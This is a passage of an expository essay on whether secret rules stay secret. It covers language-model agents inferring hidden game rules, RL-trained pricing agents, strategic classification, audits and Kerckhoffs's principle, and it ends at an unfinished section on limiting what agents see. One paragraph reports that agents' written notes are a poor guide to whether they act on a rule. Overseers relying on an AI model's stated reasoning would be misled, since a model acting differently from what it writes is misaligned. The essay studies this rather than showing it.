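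A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the model uses it. The result still means that these models had enough information to play much better. The prompt asked for a one-letter answer with no explanation, which may also have made them play worse. But when Sobotka and colleagues put the probe's estimates into the prompt, the models changed their choices without consistently earning more.

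The models also got worse at learning as the games went on. Early on, their beliefs moved by about as much as Bayes' rule requires. By the tenth round, the correlation between their updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value, and Llama was reacting too weakly to new evidence. Agents like these learn less from each later round, which weakens the argument against secrecy because it depends on long play revealing the rule. A harness can make up for this by doing the updating itself, as Kang's did.

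### Profitable moves that agents rarely try

Reinforcement learning can improve an agent's actions directly, by changing the model's weights so that actions that earned more become more likely. But this works only for actions the agent tries. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to set prices in a simulated two-firm market. The prompt described the market and showed recent prices, but didn't explain how the rival would behave.

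What the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned depended on its rival:

- Against a copy of itself, it learned to add a fixed amount to its costs and ignore the other firm's price.
- Against a rival that always copied its last price, it learned to keep its price high, because the rival would match any cut.
- Against a rival that kept undercutting it, it learned to match the cuts.

The undercutting rival had a hidden weakness. It stopped undercutting for ten periods if the model answered a cut with a price war, charging much less than both the rival and the normal competitive price. A price war was expensive but would have paid for itself. Yet none of the four models found the weakness in any of the 27 training runs against undercutting rivals, under either of the two training methods.

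In its nine main runs, Qwen3-0.6B started a price war 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 replies to a cut. The main training method compares several attempts and reinforces the actions that did better than average, so it can hardly reinforce an action the model almost never takes. The model couldn't learn from near misses either, because the rival ignored any price that wasn't low enough.

When Tran and Yu replaced a tenth of the replies with price wars during training, the model learned to start them in all four runs. In three of those runs, however, it did so only in situations like those where Tran and Yu had forced it to. A much simpler learning program that tries every price discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but it needed 30 times as much experience as the language models. With the same amount, it succeeded in one run out of 50.

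Suppose the harbour authority secretly exempts any boat that stays in harbour for a whole month from fines for the next ten months. An agent that learns by trial and error may never skip a month of fishing, and so never discover the exemption, even though it is worth far more than one month's catch. A strong habit of fishing is enough to cause this, even without a false belief about the consequences of the kind held by the owners who feared for their licences.

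Tran and Yu also found that prices alone don't show what agents have learned. Two copies of the model trained against the price-copying rival charged about twice their costs, and so did two copies trained against the undercutting rival. To tell the pairs apart, they duplicated a running market and forced one firm in the duplicate to cut its price by 10%. In the pair trained against the price-copying rival, the other firm did nothing. In the pair trained against the undercutting rival, the other firm usually matched the cut, but this made the cut unprofitable in only four of nine runs.

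What agents write is no better a guide to whether they will act on a rule. Tran and Yu also tested models that were prompted without extra training. Open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated, while GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% and did retaliate. A harbour authority that reads its agents' notes could therefore overestimate or underestimate how many will act on what they know about the limit.

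### When nobody tells the agents the payoffs

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) hid the payoffs themselves from some language model agents. Their study is a useful baseline because the agents played a single round and couldn't learn from outcomes. Four agents acted as an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, and each chose between a green option and a polluting or permissive one. Everyone going green was a Nash equilibrium in 41 scenarios, and nobody going green was an equilibrium in 12. Some agents saw a full table of payoffs, while others had to infer the payoffs from a short story, such as one about a trade embargo that makes pollution hugely profitable.

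The table shows how often the agents reached an equilibrium when the prompt didn't describe their roles' motives.

| Model | Green scenarios, hidden payoffs | Green scenarios, visible payoffs | Polluting scenarios, hidden payoffs | Polluting scenarios, visible payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 52.7% | About 0% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.1% | 16.6% | About 0% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 93.2% | 0% | 0% |
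| Mistral-7B | 98.0% | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |

With hidden payoffs, the models did very well when the payoffs favoured going green and failed almost completely when they didn't, which suggests that the models chose green by default and weren't working out the incentives. Seeing the payoffs helped the Qwen models in the polluting scenarios but hurt them in the green ones, so they weren't simply following the payoff table. When the prompt also described each role's motives, hardly any group reached the polluting equilibrium, even when the payoffs were visible. These are small, older models, but the results show that an agent can have the whole rule and still act on something else.

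In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025), copies of Gemma 3 12B played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without a description of the game, and had to work it out by trial and error. They could look up summaries of earlier rounds. The goal was for them to reach the equilibrium, where both players defect, but without extra training they moved only slightly towards it.

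Fine-tuning made the models 11.15% more likely to play the equilibrium action. But the training methods included rewards for choosing that action and for answering questions about payoffs correctly, so the models may have learned the game in training instead of inferring it during play. The study's repeated games also lasted only three to six rounds, which left little time to learn from outcomes.

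In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran a longer test in which agents fished a shared lake. Each round, agents chose how much effort to put into fishing, without being told how effort affected their catch or long-run income. They could pay to punish one another, see how a few neighbours had done, and propose and vote on a rule for the group. A run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

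On a lake where fish grew quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted all 50 rounds, while groups of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o agents typically lasted about 30. DeepSeek-R1 soon adjusted the fishing effort it proposed and cautiously raised it after round 40. GPT-4o hardly changed its proposals. Both could see the results of their fishing, but the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o misunderstood those results or understood them and didn't respond.

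Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the system. Groups that could neither see their neighbours' results nor vote on a rule lasted 16 rounds on average. Those that could only see their neighbours' results lasted 18, and those that could only vote lasted 27. Sharing results can speed up learning, as it did for the owners who pooled their fines, but here it could also lead agents to copy neighbours whose big catches paid off only in the short run. Voting helped most when the agents started out selfish. Those groups lasted 38 rounds on average when they could vote but had no information about their neighbours.

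Caution did not guarantee survival either. On the fast-growing lake, some groups of smaller models that began with a commitment to conservation caught too little to live on and starved while fish were still plentiful.

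## When secrecy costs the designer more than disclosure

Agents that infer a hidden rule may get it slightly wrong. On the lake, this can suit the designer, since an owner who guesses too low a limit leaves more fish in the water. But many designers want some people to meet the rule. A lender loses business if good borrowers misjudge its criteria, so it can be worse off keeping them secret than publishing them.

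### People who change to fit a rule

*Strategic classification* is the study of rules for accepting or refusing people who can change what the rule measures, with some effort or expense. The designer chooses a rule, and each applicant then makes the easiest change that will get them accepted, if acceptance is worth it. A designer who expects this can allow for it, usually by raising the threshold for acceptance.

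Most of the research assumes that applicants know the rule exactly. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) points out that applicants seldom do, and that researchers haven't settled on a standard way to model partial knowledge.

### One point too low

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants, ten at each whole number from 0 to 99, and only those with a true score of 60 or more will repay. Applicants will raise their scores by up to ten points to get a loan, but this doesn't make them more likely to repay. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 60, the 100 applicants with scores from 50 to 59 raise their scores to 60 and get loans they won't repay. The lender therefore publishes a cut-off of 70. Applicants with true scores from 60 to 69 raise them to 70, but those below 60 won't add enough points to qualify, so the lender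 lends to everyone who will repay and no one else.

Suppose the lender keeps the cut-off of 70 secret, and applicants conclude from other people's results that it is 69. Those with scores from 59 to 68 raise them to 69, while those who already have 69 do nothing. The lender refuses them all, including 100 good borrowers. If applicants guess 71 instead, the lender loses only the ten good borrowers with a score of 60, who think the cut-off is out of reach. The others raise their scores slightly more than they need to and get their loans.

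Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error the *price of opacity*. If f is the lender's real rule and f̂ is the applicants' estimate of it:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here err(f, f̂) is the share of applicants the lender misjudges when they respond to their estimate of the rule, and err(f, f) is the share when they respond to the real rule. In the example, the price is 10% if applicants guess 69 and 1% if they guess 71.

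Ghalme and colleagues prove that whenever secrecy changes a decision in their model, it turns an acceptance into a refusal. Some of these refusals are correct because the published rule would have accepted an unqualified person, but the share of applicants correctly refused this way can't exceed that rule's error rate. So if secrecy changes the decision for a share of applicants more than twice that error rate, it must do more harm than good.

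### Tests with simulated applicants

In one test, Ghalme and colleagues gave applicants normally distributed scores and counted the top half as qualified. Each applicant estimated the cut-off from a sample of other people's scores and results. With very small samples, the price of opacity was about 0.5, so the lender refused nearly all the qualified applicants. The price fell to about 0.3 when the sample included around 100 people, then hardly changed with larger samples, even though the applicants' estimates were almost perfect.

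The loan example suggests why. About half of the estimates of the cut-off will be too low, however accurate they become, and an applicant who stops just below the cut-off fails. In a related test, the price was about 0.35 in roughly half of the runs and zero in the rest.

Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 real loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. They counted applicants as creditworthy if Prosper had given them one of its top three risk grades, so the test measures agreement with those grades, not repayment. The lender used a method from Hardt and colleagues that accounts for gaming. When simulated applicants knew the lender's rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary rule if nobody changed anything. When they had to estimate the rule from a few examples, its accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower. With 4,096 examples each, it was still about 4 points lower.

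Secrecy hurt applicants more than it hurt the lender. With few examples to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants missed out on a loan they would have got had they known the rule. The lender's overall error rose much less because secrecy also kept out some people whom the published rule would have wrongly accepted.

In another test, applicants learned only from their contacts on Prosper's social network. One applicant would have qualified without changing anything, but the lender had refused almost everyone she knew. She changed her details in response, and the lender refused her because of the changes. Another could have qualified with reasonable effort but had too few contacts to realize it, and didn't try.

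These applicants have only one attempt and, in the main tests, leave no margin for error. In the loan example, someone who fails at 69 and can reapply next month will probably try 70. Experience therefore reduces the price of opacity, though only slowly for people who seldom apply. Once applicants know the exact cut-off, the price of opacity is zero, and secrecy neither harms nor protects the lender.

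### The designer is in the dark too

A lender that hides its cut-off also finds it harder to choose a good one, because it doesn't know what applicants will think the cut-off is. The table shows how many of the 1,000 applicants the lender would misjudge under each of two secret cut-offs.

| What applicants do | Mistakes with a cut-off of 60 | Mistakes with a cut-off of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave their scores alone | 0 | 100 |
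| Guess one point too low | 0 | 100 |
| Guess correctly | 100 | 0 |
| Guess one point too high | 90 | 10 |

A lender that publishes its cut-off knows that applicants will respond as in the third row, so it can choose 70. If it keeps the cut-off secret, it has to guess which row applies. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a designer could learn a nearly optimal secret rule from enough data if it could predict how applicants would respond to every possible secret rule. For example, a lender that knew applicants would always guess one point too high could set its cut-off at 69 and make no mistakes.

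The table also shows that the price of opacity can be negative. If the cut-off is 60 and applicants guess 59, secrecy reduces the number of mistakes from 100 to none. Ghalme and colleagues found a case with two overlapping groups of applicants where the price stayed clearly negative even as the estimates improved. They add that a secret rule can sometimes produce fewer mistakes than even the best public one. That can't happen in the loan example, because publishing a cut-off of 70 already avoids every mistake.

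This benefit will probably disappear if the lender keeps using the same cut-off, because it depends on bad borrowers stopping at 59 and never trying 60. The first to try 60 gets a loan, and if that borrower tells the others, the lender will soon have 100 bad loans.

### Rules that change before applicants catch up

The lender in this example knows which scores go with repayment. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a designer that has to learn this from its mistakes, changing its rule as it goes. Applicants arrive one at a time and know all the earlier rules but not the current one, as they might if universities published each year's cut-off afterwards.

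Each applicant responds to a weighted average of the past rules. The most recent rule has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. Over a long history, these weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough measure of how many rounds applicants remember. The sum is 2 if γ is 0.5 and 10 if γ is 0.9.

Hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by either of two factors:

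- *1/(1 − γ)*, the length of applicants' memory.
- *k_in*, the largest number of different starting profiles that applicants could change into the same profile.

Secrecy does more harm when applicants have longer memories, because they keep aiming at the old rule for longer. Suppose a college has long admitted people with a mathematics certificate, but switches to physics after finding that a physics certificate is a better sign of talent. Good applicants have time to earn only one. If the college announces the change, the next good applicant chooses physics. If it says nothing and γ is 0.9, applicants who follow the average of past rules keep choosing mathematics until the new rule has applied for seven rounds. With one good applicant per round, the college turns away seven good applicants. If γ is 0.99, it turns away 69.

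The factor k_in matters because applicants who have to guess the rule may change their profiles even when they can't pass, which hides their real profiles from the designer. Applicants who know they can't pass have no reason to change anything, so the designer sees their real profiles and can learn from any mistake it makes about them. If 20 kinds of applicant could have produced the profile the designer sees, it may make up to about 20 times as many mistakes before it finds out which kind it is misjudging. Shao and colleagues show that this can happen even with a published rule, if applicants who have no chance of passing change their profiles for no reason.

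They prove that each factor is unavoidable in some situations, but not that a designer ever has to face both in full. They also give a method whose number of mistakes grows by no more than the product of the two factors, apart from a logarithmic term. If there are only a few candidate rules, a designer can instead keep its mistakes roughly in line with the number of rules by accepting anyone whom at least one remaining rule would accept.

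The bounds apply to deterministic algorithms, which choose each rule without randomness, and to the worst possible sequence of applicants. A typical designer may do much better. Shao and colleagues also assume that some rule would judge everyone correctly if applicants responded to it. A designer that used this rule throughout would make no mistakes, even if it kept the rule secret. The extra mistakes therefore come from changing a secret rule, and a designer that does so to stay ahead of people who game it may also lose the people it wants to accept.

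Choosing the rule at random doesn't necessarily make secrecy better for the designer. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) studies a designer who can draw a new rule for each applicant. If applicants see the result of the draw before they respond, the designer can do almost as well in the long run as with the best fixed rule. If they know only the odds, the designer's extra mistakes compared with that rule can grow in proportion to the number of applicants. The designer benefits from hiding the draw from whoever chooses the next applicant, but not from hiding it from the applicant, who responds more usefully when they know the actual rule.

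### Drivers who can't see the traffic

Hiding information can do even more damage when people slow one another down. In *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games*, Li and Duan (2024) model drivers who choose between a road with a fixed travel time and others where conditions vary. A navigation platform collects drivers' reports and decides what to show later drivers. The *price of anarchy* is the worst-case ratio of the total travel cost when drivers choose selfishly to the lowest possible total.

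If the platform shows everyone everything, the price of anarchy is more than 2, because too few drivers try the uncertain roads and report back. If it hides everything, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Drivers who see nothing have to rely on long-run averages, so they may keep entering a road long after a jam has built up.

Li and Duan propose hiding everything from one group of drivers and giving the others random recommendations whose odds depend on current conditions. This keeps the price of anarchy below 5/4, and they prove that no other policy based on information alone can guarantee a lower bound. Some secrecy therefore helps, and it can last because road conditions keep changing and the platform draws new recommendations each time. But the platform is hiding traffic conditions rather than a rule for judging drivers, so we can infer little from the result about secret cut-offs.

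### Paying for one of two jobs

A familiar argument for secrecy is that students who don't know the exam questions have to study the whole syllabus. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended keeping the content of civil service tests secret for this reason in 1830. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when the same argument holds for pay.

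Suppose a boat's owner wants a skipper to catch fish and keep the boat in good repair. Some skippers find fishing easier and others find repairs easier, but the owner doesn't know which kind the skipper is. If the owner pays the same published rate for both jobs, the skipper does only the easier one. Offering a choice of two contracts doesn't solve this, because skippers prefer the one that pays more for the job they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that if pay has to rise in proportion to results, no menu of published contracts can get both kinds of skipper to do both jobs.

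The owner can instead announce that a coin toss at the end of the season will decide whether the bonus depends on the catch or the repairs. A skipper who does only one job might then get no bonus, and can insure against this by doing some of each.

The more the skipper dislikes risk, the more evenly they divide their effort between the two jobs. In this version of the model, the gap between the effort on each job is ln λ / (rβ), as long as the skipper does some of both. Here λ is the cost of effort on the harder job relative to the easier one, r is the skipper's aversion to risk, and β is the bonus rate. Suppose λ is 1.2 and β is 1. If r is 4, the skipper puts 55% of their effort into the easier job. If r is 1, they put in 71%, and if r is below about 0.4, they ignore the harder job.

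The coin toss can beat the best published contract only if three conditions hold:

- The owner doesn't know which job the skipper finds easier.
- The skipper dislikes risk enough to do both jobs.
- The owner's need for both jobs outweighs the skipper's preference for one of them.

Even then, secrecy may cost too much, because the owner has to pay the skipper extra to accept the risk. Ederer and colleagues show that secrecy is worth the cost if balance matters enough to the owner and the skipper only slightly prefers one job. It is also worth the cost if the skipper is very averse to risk and the owner can measure results accurately. In the limit, the owner earns as much as if they knew the skipper's preference.

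The comparison leaves out more complicated published contracts. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if any formula were allowed, a published one could always give the skipper the same incentives as the coin toss for less money. They defend simple contracts as easier to understand.

The model covers only one season. More seasons shouldn't teach the skipper anything useful if the owner tosses the coin again each time, since the skipper already knows the odds and both ways of calculating the bonus. If the owner tossed the coin once and secretly used the result every season, the skipper would learn it on the first payday and drop the job it rewarded less. Exams need new questions each year for the same reason. But a skipper who expects many more tosses may worry less about losing one of them, and go back to favouring the easier job.

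In a variation without the coin toss, the owner looks at both results and then chooses which of the two bonus formulas to use. Ederer and colleagues found that this is at least as good for the owner as the coin toss. An owner who wants to save money will choose the formula that pays less, which is usually the one that rewards the neglected job. A skipper who learns this has even more reason to do both jobs, so this version can keep working when repeated, with nothing kept secret.

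### Naming some of the possible rules

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) considers designers that disclose part of a fixed rule. The designer names a set of possible rules that must include the real one. For example, a lender might announce that it ignores collateral, or an employer might say that interviews will cover certain topics. Applicants start with the same beliefs about the rule, discard the rules the designer has excluded, and respond to those that remain.

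In one of their examples, with scores multiplied by 100 here, applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 200, and only those with at least 190 are qualified. Applicants are willing to add up to 100 points to pass. The best pass mark to publish is 200, but everyone who starts with at least 100 can reach it, so the designer wrongly passes the 45% of applicants who start between 100 and 190.

Now suppose the designer keeps the pass mark of 200 secret, and applicants think there is a 90% chance it is 180 and a 10% chance it is 200. Going from 180 to 200 raises their perceived chance of passing by only 10 percentage points, which is worth ten points of effort. Only applicants who already have at least 190 reach 200, so the designer judges everyone correctly.

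In this case the designer can say nothing, because naming 180 and 200 would only repeat what applicants already believe. Partial disclosure can be better than silence if applicants have more possibilities in mind. Suppose they give a pass mark of 150 a 50% chance, 180 a 45% chance and 200 a 5% chance. Raising a score to 200 then seems worth only five points of effort, so qualified applicants with scores below 195 don't try, and they fail. If the designer truthfully rules out 150, the chances of the other two return to 90% and 10%, and all the qualified applicants pass.

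The gain disappears if the same applicants try again and the pass mark is still 200. Those who aimed for 180 have failed, so they know the pass mark is 200, and next time everyone who starts with at least 100 will reach it. Doval and Smolin's calibrated mechanisms exclude this kind of one-time advantage. Cohen and colleagues suggest that applicants form their beliefs from the rule's past use, but applicants who had often seen the rule used would be unlikely to give the wrong pass mark a 90% chance.

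Drawing a fresh pass mark at random each time wouldn't save this scheme. Suppose the designer made the applicants' beliefs correct by using a pass mark of 180 nine times out of ten and 200 otherwise. Unqualified applicants who start with 90 or more, who are half of all applicants, would have at least 180 and pass nine times out of ten. The designer would again misjudge 45% of applicants, the same share as with a published pass mark of 200. The designer's whole advantage came from the applicants' false belief, unlike the skipper's coin toss, which works on someone who knows the true odds.

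## Secrets that last: keys, random draws, changing rules and limited feedback

The skipper's coin toss keeps working because the owner hides only how the coin will land, not how pay depends on it. Cryptographers have relied on a similar division for more than a century, publishing their methods and hiding a small piece of information that they can easily replace.

### A public method and a secret key

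*Security through obscurity* means protecting a system by hiding how it works. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs warned armies in 1883 not to depend on it. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should not need to be secret, and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtains it. He also said correspondents must be able to change the *key*, the small secret that determines how the cipher scrambles a message. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the principle as "the enemy knows the system", which cryptographers call Shannon's maxim.

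CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, gives two reasons keys make better secrets than methods. People can use different keys at different times and places, so a stolen key exposes little. If they choose keys at random, they can also calculate how hard a key is to guess, which nobody can do for a secret method.

A good cipher also doesn't reveal how close a guess is. The agent searching for one of 1,024 catch limits needed only ten tests because each result ruled out half the remaining candidates. A wrong key produces gibberish whether it differs from the right one in one digit or in all of them, so each guess rules out only one key. A common modern key has 128 binary digits. If the cipher has no flaw that allows a shortcut, a machine that tried a trillion keys a second would take about five billion billion years, on average, to find the key.

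A random key that is used only once can hide a message perfectly. Suppose the harbour authority radios a boat's catch of 12 tons to its office. They share a key of 57, chosen at random from 0 to 99, so the authority adds 57 and sends 69. If the total reaches 100, it subtracts 100. An eavesdropper who knows the method can't tell whether 69 means 12 with a key of 57 or 30 with a key of 39. Both keys are equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the eavesdropper's posterior equals the prior.

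If the authority uses 57 again the next month and sends 67, the eavesdropper learns that the catch has fallen by two tons. Later messages give evidence about a reused key because the key stays the same. Perfect secrecy therefore requires a supply of new keys as long as all the messages together, and the authority must deliver those keys safely in advance.

Methods are much harder to replace. The designers of TETRA, a radio standard that many police forces use, kept its ciphers secret for decades. In 2023, Dutch researchers who had extracted the ciphers from a radio published the flaws they found. One cipher used an 80-bit key but was only as strong as a 32-bit one, so an ordinary computer could try every possibility. A lender whose scoring formula leaks has a similar problem. The lender can change a password in a minute, but its formula may reflect years of repayment data, and it probably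 has no equally good replacement.

### What attackers learn from each attempt

Military secrecy often works well even though it breaks Kerckhoffs's principle. The law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes. In Swire's model, disclosure can help attackers by revealing a weakness and defenders by teaching them how to fix it. Combining the two effects gives four cases.

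| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets, which defenders should hide | Warnings that defenders should share only with one another |
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Facts already in the public domain | Open-source software, which developers should publish |

The value of secrecy depends largely on whether attackers can try again. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who has seen it will walk around it. The same reasoning applies to the lake's secret limit.

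| Consideration | Hidden pit | Secret catch limit |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the first attempt | The trespasser falls in | Owners who are unsure of the limit stop at 10 tons |
| Further attempts | Few, because each is dangerous | One per boat every month, at the price of a fine |
| What an attempt reveals | Where the pit is | Whether that catch is over the limit |
| Communication | None, if the trespasser can't get out | Owners can compare fines in the harbour |
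| Changing the defence | The defender can dig a new pit overnight | The authority can change the limit, but has to protect the same fish |

Hiding how software works is usually more like hiding the catch limit than hiding the pit. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which freeze it permanently. A hacker with one copy will probably fail, but a hacker with many copies can try all twelve and tell others which one works. There is a stronger case for keeping a troopship's route secret because, as CITP notes, the navy can't encrypt a ship. The enemy also has only one crossing in which to discover the route.

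Dave Aitel, a security researcher, rejected Swire's comparison with physical defences. In *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), he argued that someone who analyses their own copy of a program can always restore it to an earlier state, so a trap that freezes it doesn't stop them. Swire replied that attackers don't always have their own copy, because the program may run on someone else's computer. Both points apply to hidden rules. Applicants can test an eligibility checker as often as they like if it runs on their own computers, but a lender that runs it on its own server can count and limit the tests.

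Aitel also complained that nobody could test the model's claims, and it does give only rough rankings, without numbers. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) added that defenders find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that those who underestimate it make bad decisions. Swire agreed that estimating this is often hard. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004), he described his aim as finding out how far Kerckhoffs's assumption extends beyond cryptography.

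### Obscurity as a delay

A secret that won't last may still be useful for a while. Miessler argues in *Secrecy (Obscurity) is a Valid Security Layer* that hiding details reduces successful attacks if the defender adds it to security that is already solid and tested. Smith (2022), in *Effective Security by Obscurity*, also recommends secrecy as a supplement to other measures.

Keeping a flaw secret most clearly helps when somebody is already fixing it. If attackers would need a month to find the flaw and the company can fix it in a week, keeping quiet for that week protects users. Network security experts told Swire that knowledge of new attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script and can't work out what to do if one step fails.

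Secrecy also delays people who would have reported flaws. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) model how attackers and well-meaning researchers respond to openness, and prove that, under conditions they consider realistic, systems that hide how they work are more likely to suffer successful attacks than open ones. This is a strong argument against secrecy as a general policy, but it doesn't settle whether a company should stay silent for a week while it repairs a flaw.

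### How Claude traced the curve seeds

In a recent case from cryptography, a long delay ended suddenly. Many websites and devices sign messages digitally using mathematical objects called elliptic curves. The curves are public, and each user's security depends on a private key. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of curves with the *seeds* that had produced them. Anyone could run a seed through a public scrambling procedure and check that it led to the curve. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from.

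The NSA could in theory have tried seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that people had some reason to suspect this, because the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best explanation until then. Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, remembered that the seeds came from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody found a phrase that worked.

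In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model, without mentioning the joke. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Claude found the answer in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number. The NSA's program had started it from the computer's clock.

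In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) rewrote the procedure and confirmed the result. For P-256, one of the curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997. The program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator, rejecting those that didn't give a valid curve, and reached the published seed on its 1,842nd attempt. It is still unexplained why the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published.

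The discovery makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. Two cryptographers had described how the NSA could target a hypothetical class of weak curves if it could choose among 2⁷⁰ seeds. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds after each, it would have had only about a billion (2³⁰) options. Valsorda concludes that this rules out the technique.

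Knowing exactly how the NSA produced the seeds doesn't help anyone forge a signature, because the private keys are still secret. The curves therefore passed Kerckhoffs's test, and the main harm from the missing explanation was 26 years of distrust. But the case also supports Shostack's warning about estimating what attackers can learn. The published seeds always contained enough evidence to identify their source, so a designer would have been badly wrong to treat people's failure to find it as a measure of safety.

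### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

In a random audit, the designer can publish everything except who will be audited next. Suppose a tax office audits 10% of returns at random and charges a fine of 100 to anyone it catches cheating. Cheating then costs 10 on average, so someone who would gain 8 by cheating loses 2 on average, while someone who would gain 12 still comes out 2 ahead.

Experience doesn't change either calculation. The tax office told both people at the start that the odds are 10%, and after a thousand rounds neither knows whether the next draw will pick them. To deter the second person, the office has to raise the fine above 120 or the odds above 12%. People who dislike risk may stay honest at lower odds, but the office can't count on that.

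The office could deter the second person for a while by letting them believe the chance was 20%. With one draw per round, they would need about 125 rounds to shift the odds between the two possibilities a hundredfold. Meanwhile, anyone who believed the chance was 5% would cheat.

Random audits have drawbacks even when they work. Honest people have to go through them too, and two people who cheat by the same amount can end up with very different bills. If the office makes up for rare audits with huge fines, an unlucky few may be unable to pay.

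The draw also has to be unpredictable, which an ordinary random number generator can't guarantee. Suppose the harbour authority picks one boat in five for inspection each month, using a generator like drand48 that it started from the clock at some point last year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so an owner who knows the program can try every possible starting time and discard those that don't match past inspections. Each inspection leaves about one candidate in five, so after twelve months usually only the right one remains, and the owner can predict every later inspection. The authority can prevent this by starting a stronger generator from a long, truly random key, or by drawing numbered balls from a bag.

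### Changing the rule

A designer can also let the hidden fact change. In Aumann and Maschler's model, the closed bay stays the same all season, and the authority can earn at most $250 a month in the long run. Now suppose the closure has a one-in-three chance each month of moving to the other bay. The owner knows these odds and sees where the inspector goes, but still doesn't see the fines or whether the closure has moved.

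What the owner learns now goes out of date. Let p be the probability that the north bay is closed this month, and s the chance of a move. Next month the probability is:

p′ = 1/2 + (1 − 2s)(p − 1/2)

If the owner is certain this month that the north bay is closed, the probability of closure falls to 67% next month, 56% the month after and 52% the month after that, unless the inspector reveals something new. It approaches 50%, the share of months each bay is closed in the long run.

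The authority can therefore use its secret, let the owner forget, and use it again:

1. When the owner thinks both bays are equally likely, the inspector goes to the closed one. The authority earns $500 on average, and the owner learns which bay it was.
2. Next month, the owner thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the same bay is closed. If the closure has moved, the inspector follows it. If it hasn't, the inspector tosses a coin to choose a bay. The owner then has a one-in-three chance of a fine in either bay, so the authority earns $333.
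3. If the inspector goes to the bay that seemed more likely, the owner knows that it is closed, and the authority repeats step 2. If the inspector goes to the other bay, the owner is back to even odds, and the authority returns to step 1.

The authority spends 40% of months in step 1 and 60% in step 2, so it averages $400 a month. Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues proved in *On a Markov Game with One-Sided Information* (2010) that it can't do better in this case. If the closure were equally likely to move or stay, the owner's knowledge would be useless by the next month, and the authority could earn $500 every month.

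Slow changes protect much less. If the chance of a move is 5% a month, the owner's advantage takes nearly seven months to fall by half. An owner who can test a bay every month will learn about changes much faster than that.

Predictable changes give even less protection, because the schedule is just a longer rule to learn. An agent that writes programs worked out a limit that fell every third month from only six months of results. If the changes are random, agents can still learn the odds, but this may do no harm. Suppose the authority draws a new catch limit each month from 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 tons and fines every excess catch $4,000. A small-boat owner who lands 11 tons instead of 10 gains $500 but has a one-in-five chance of a fine, which costs $800 on average, for an average net loss of $300. An owner who knows these odds does best to stop at 10 tons, whereas under a fixed limit of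 12 they would land 12 once they had learned it. The authority could therefore publish the odds.

Changing the limit also burdens honest crews. The authority originally chose 12 tons because its scales were imprecise, so in months when the limit is 10, a bad reading could get an honest crew fined. People who want to comply also have to keep up with the changes, and some fail to, like the good applicants who went on earning mathematics certificates after the college had switched to physics. Swire recalls that when he worked in government, he had to replace his password every 90 days, usually just after he had memorized the old one.

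Some rules can't change much without losing their purpose. If the fish spawn only in the north bay, closing the south bay makes the closures harder for owners to predict but doesn't protect the fish.

### Limiting what agents see

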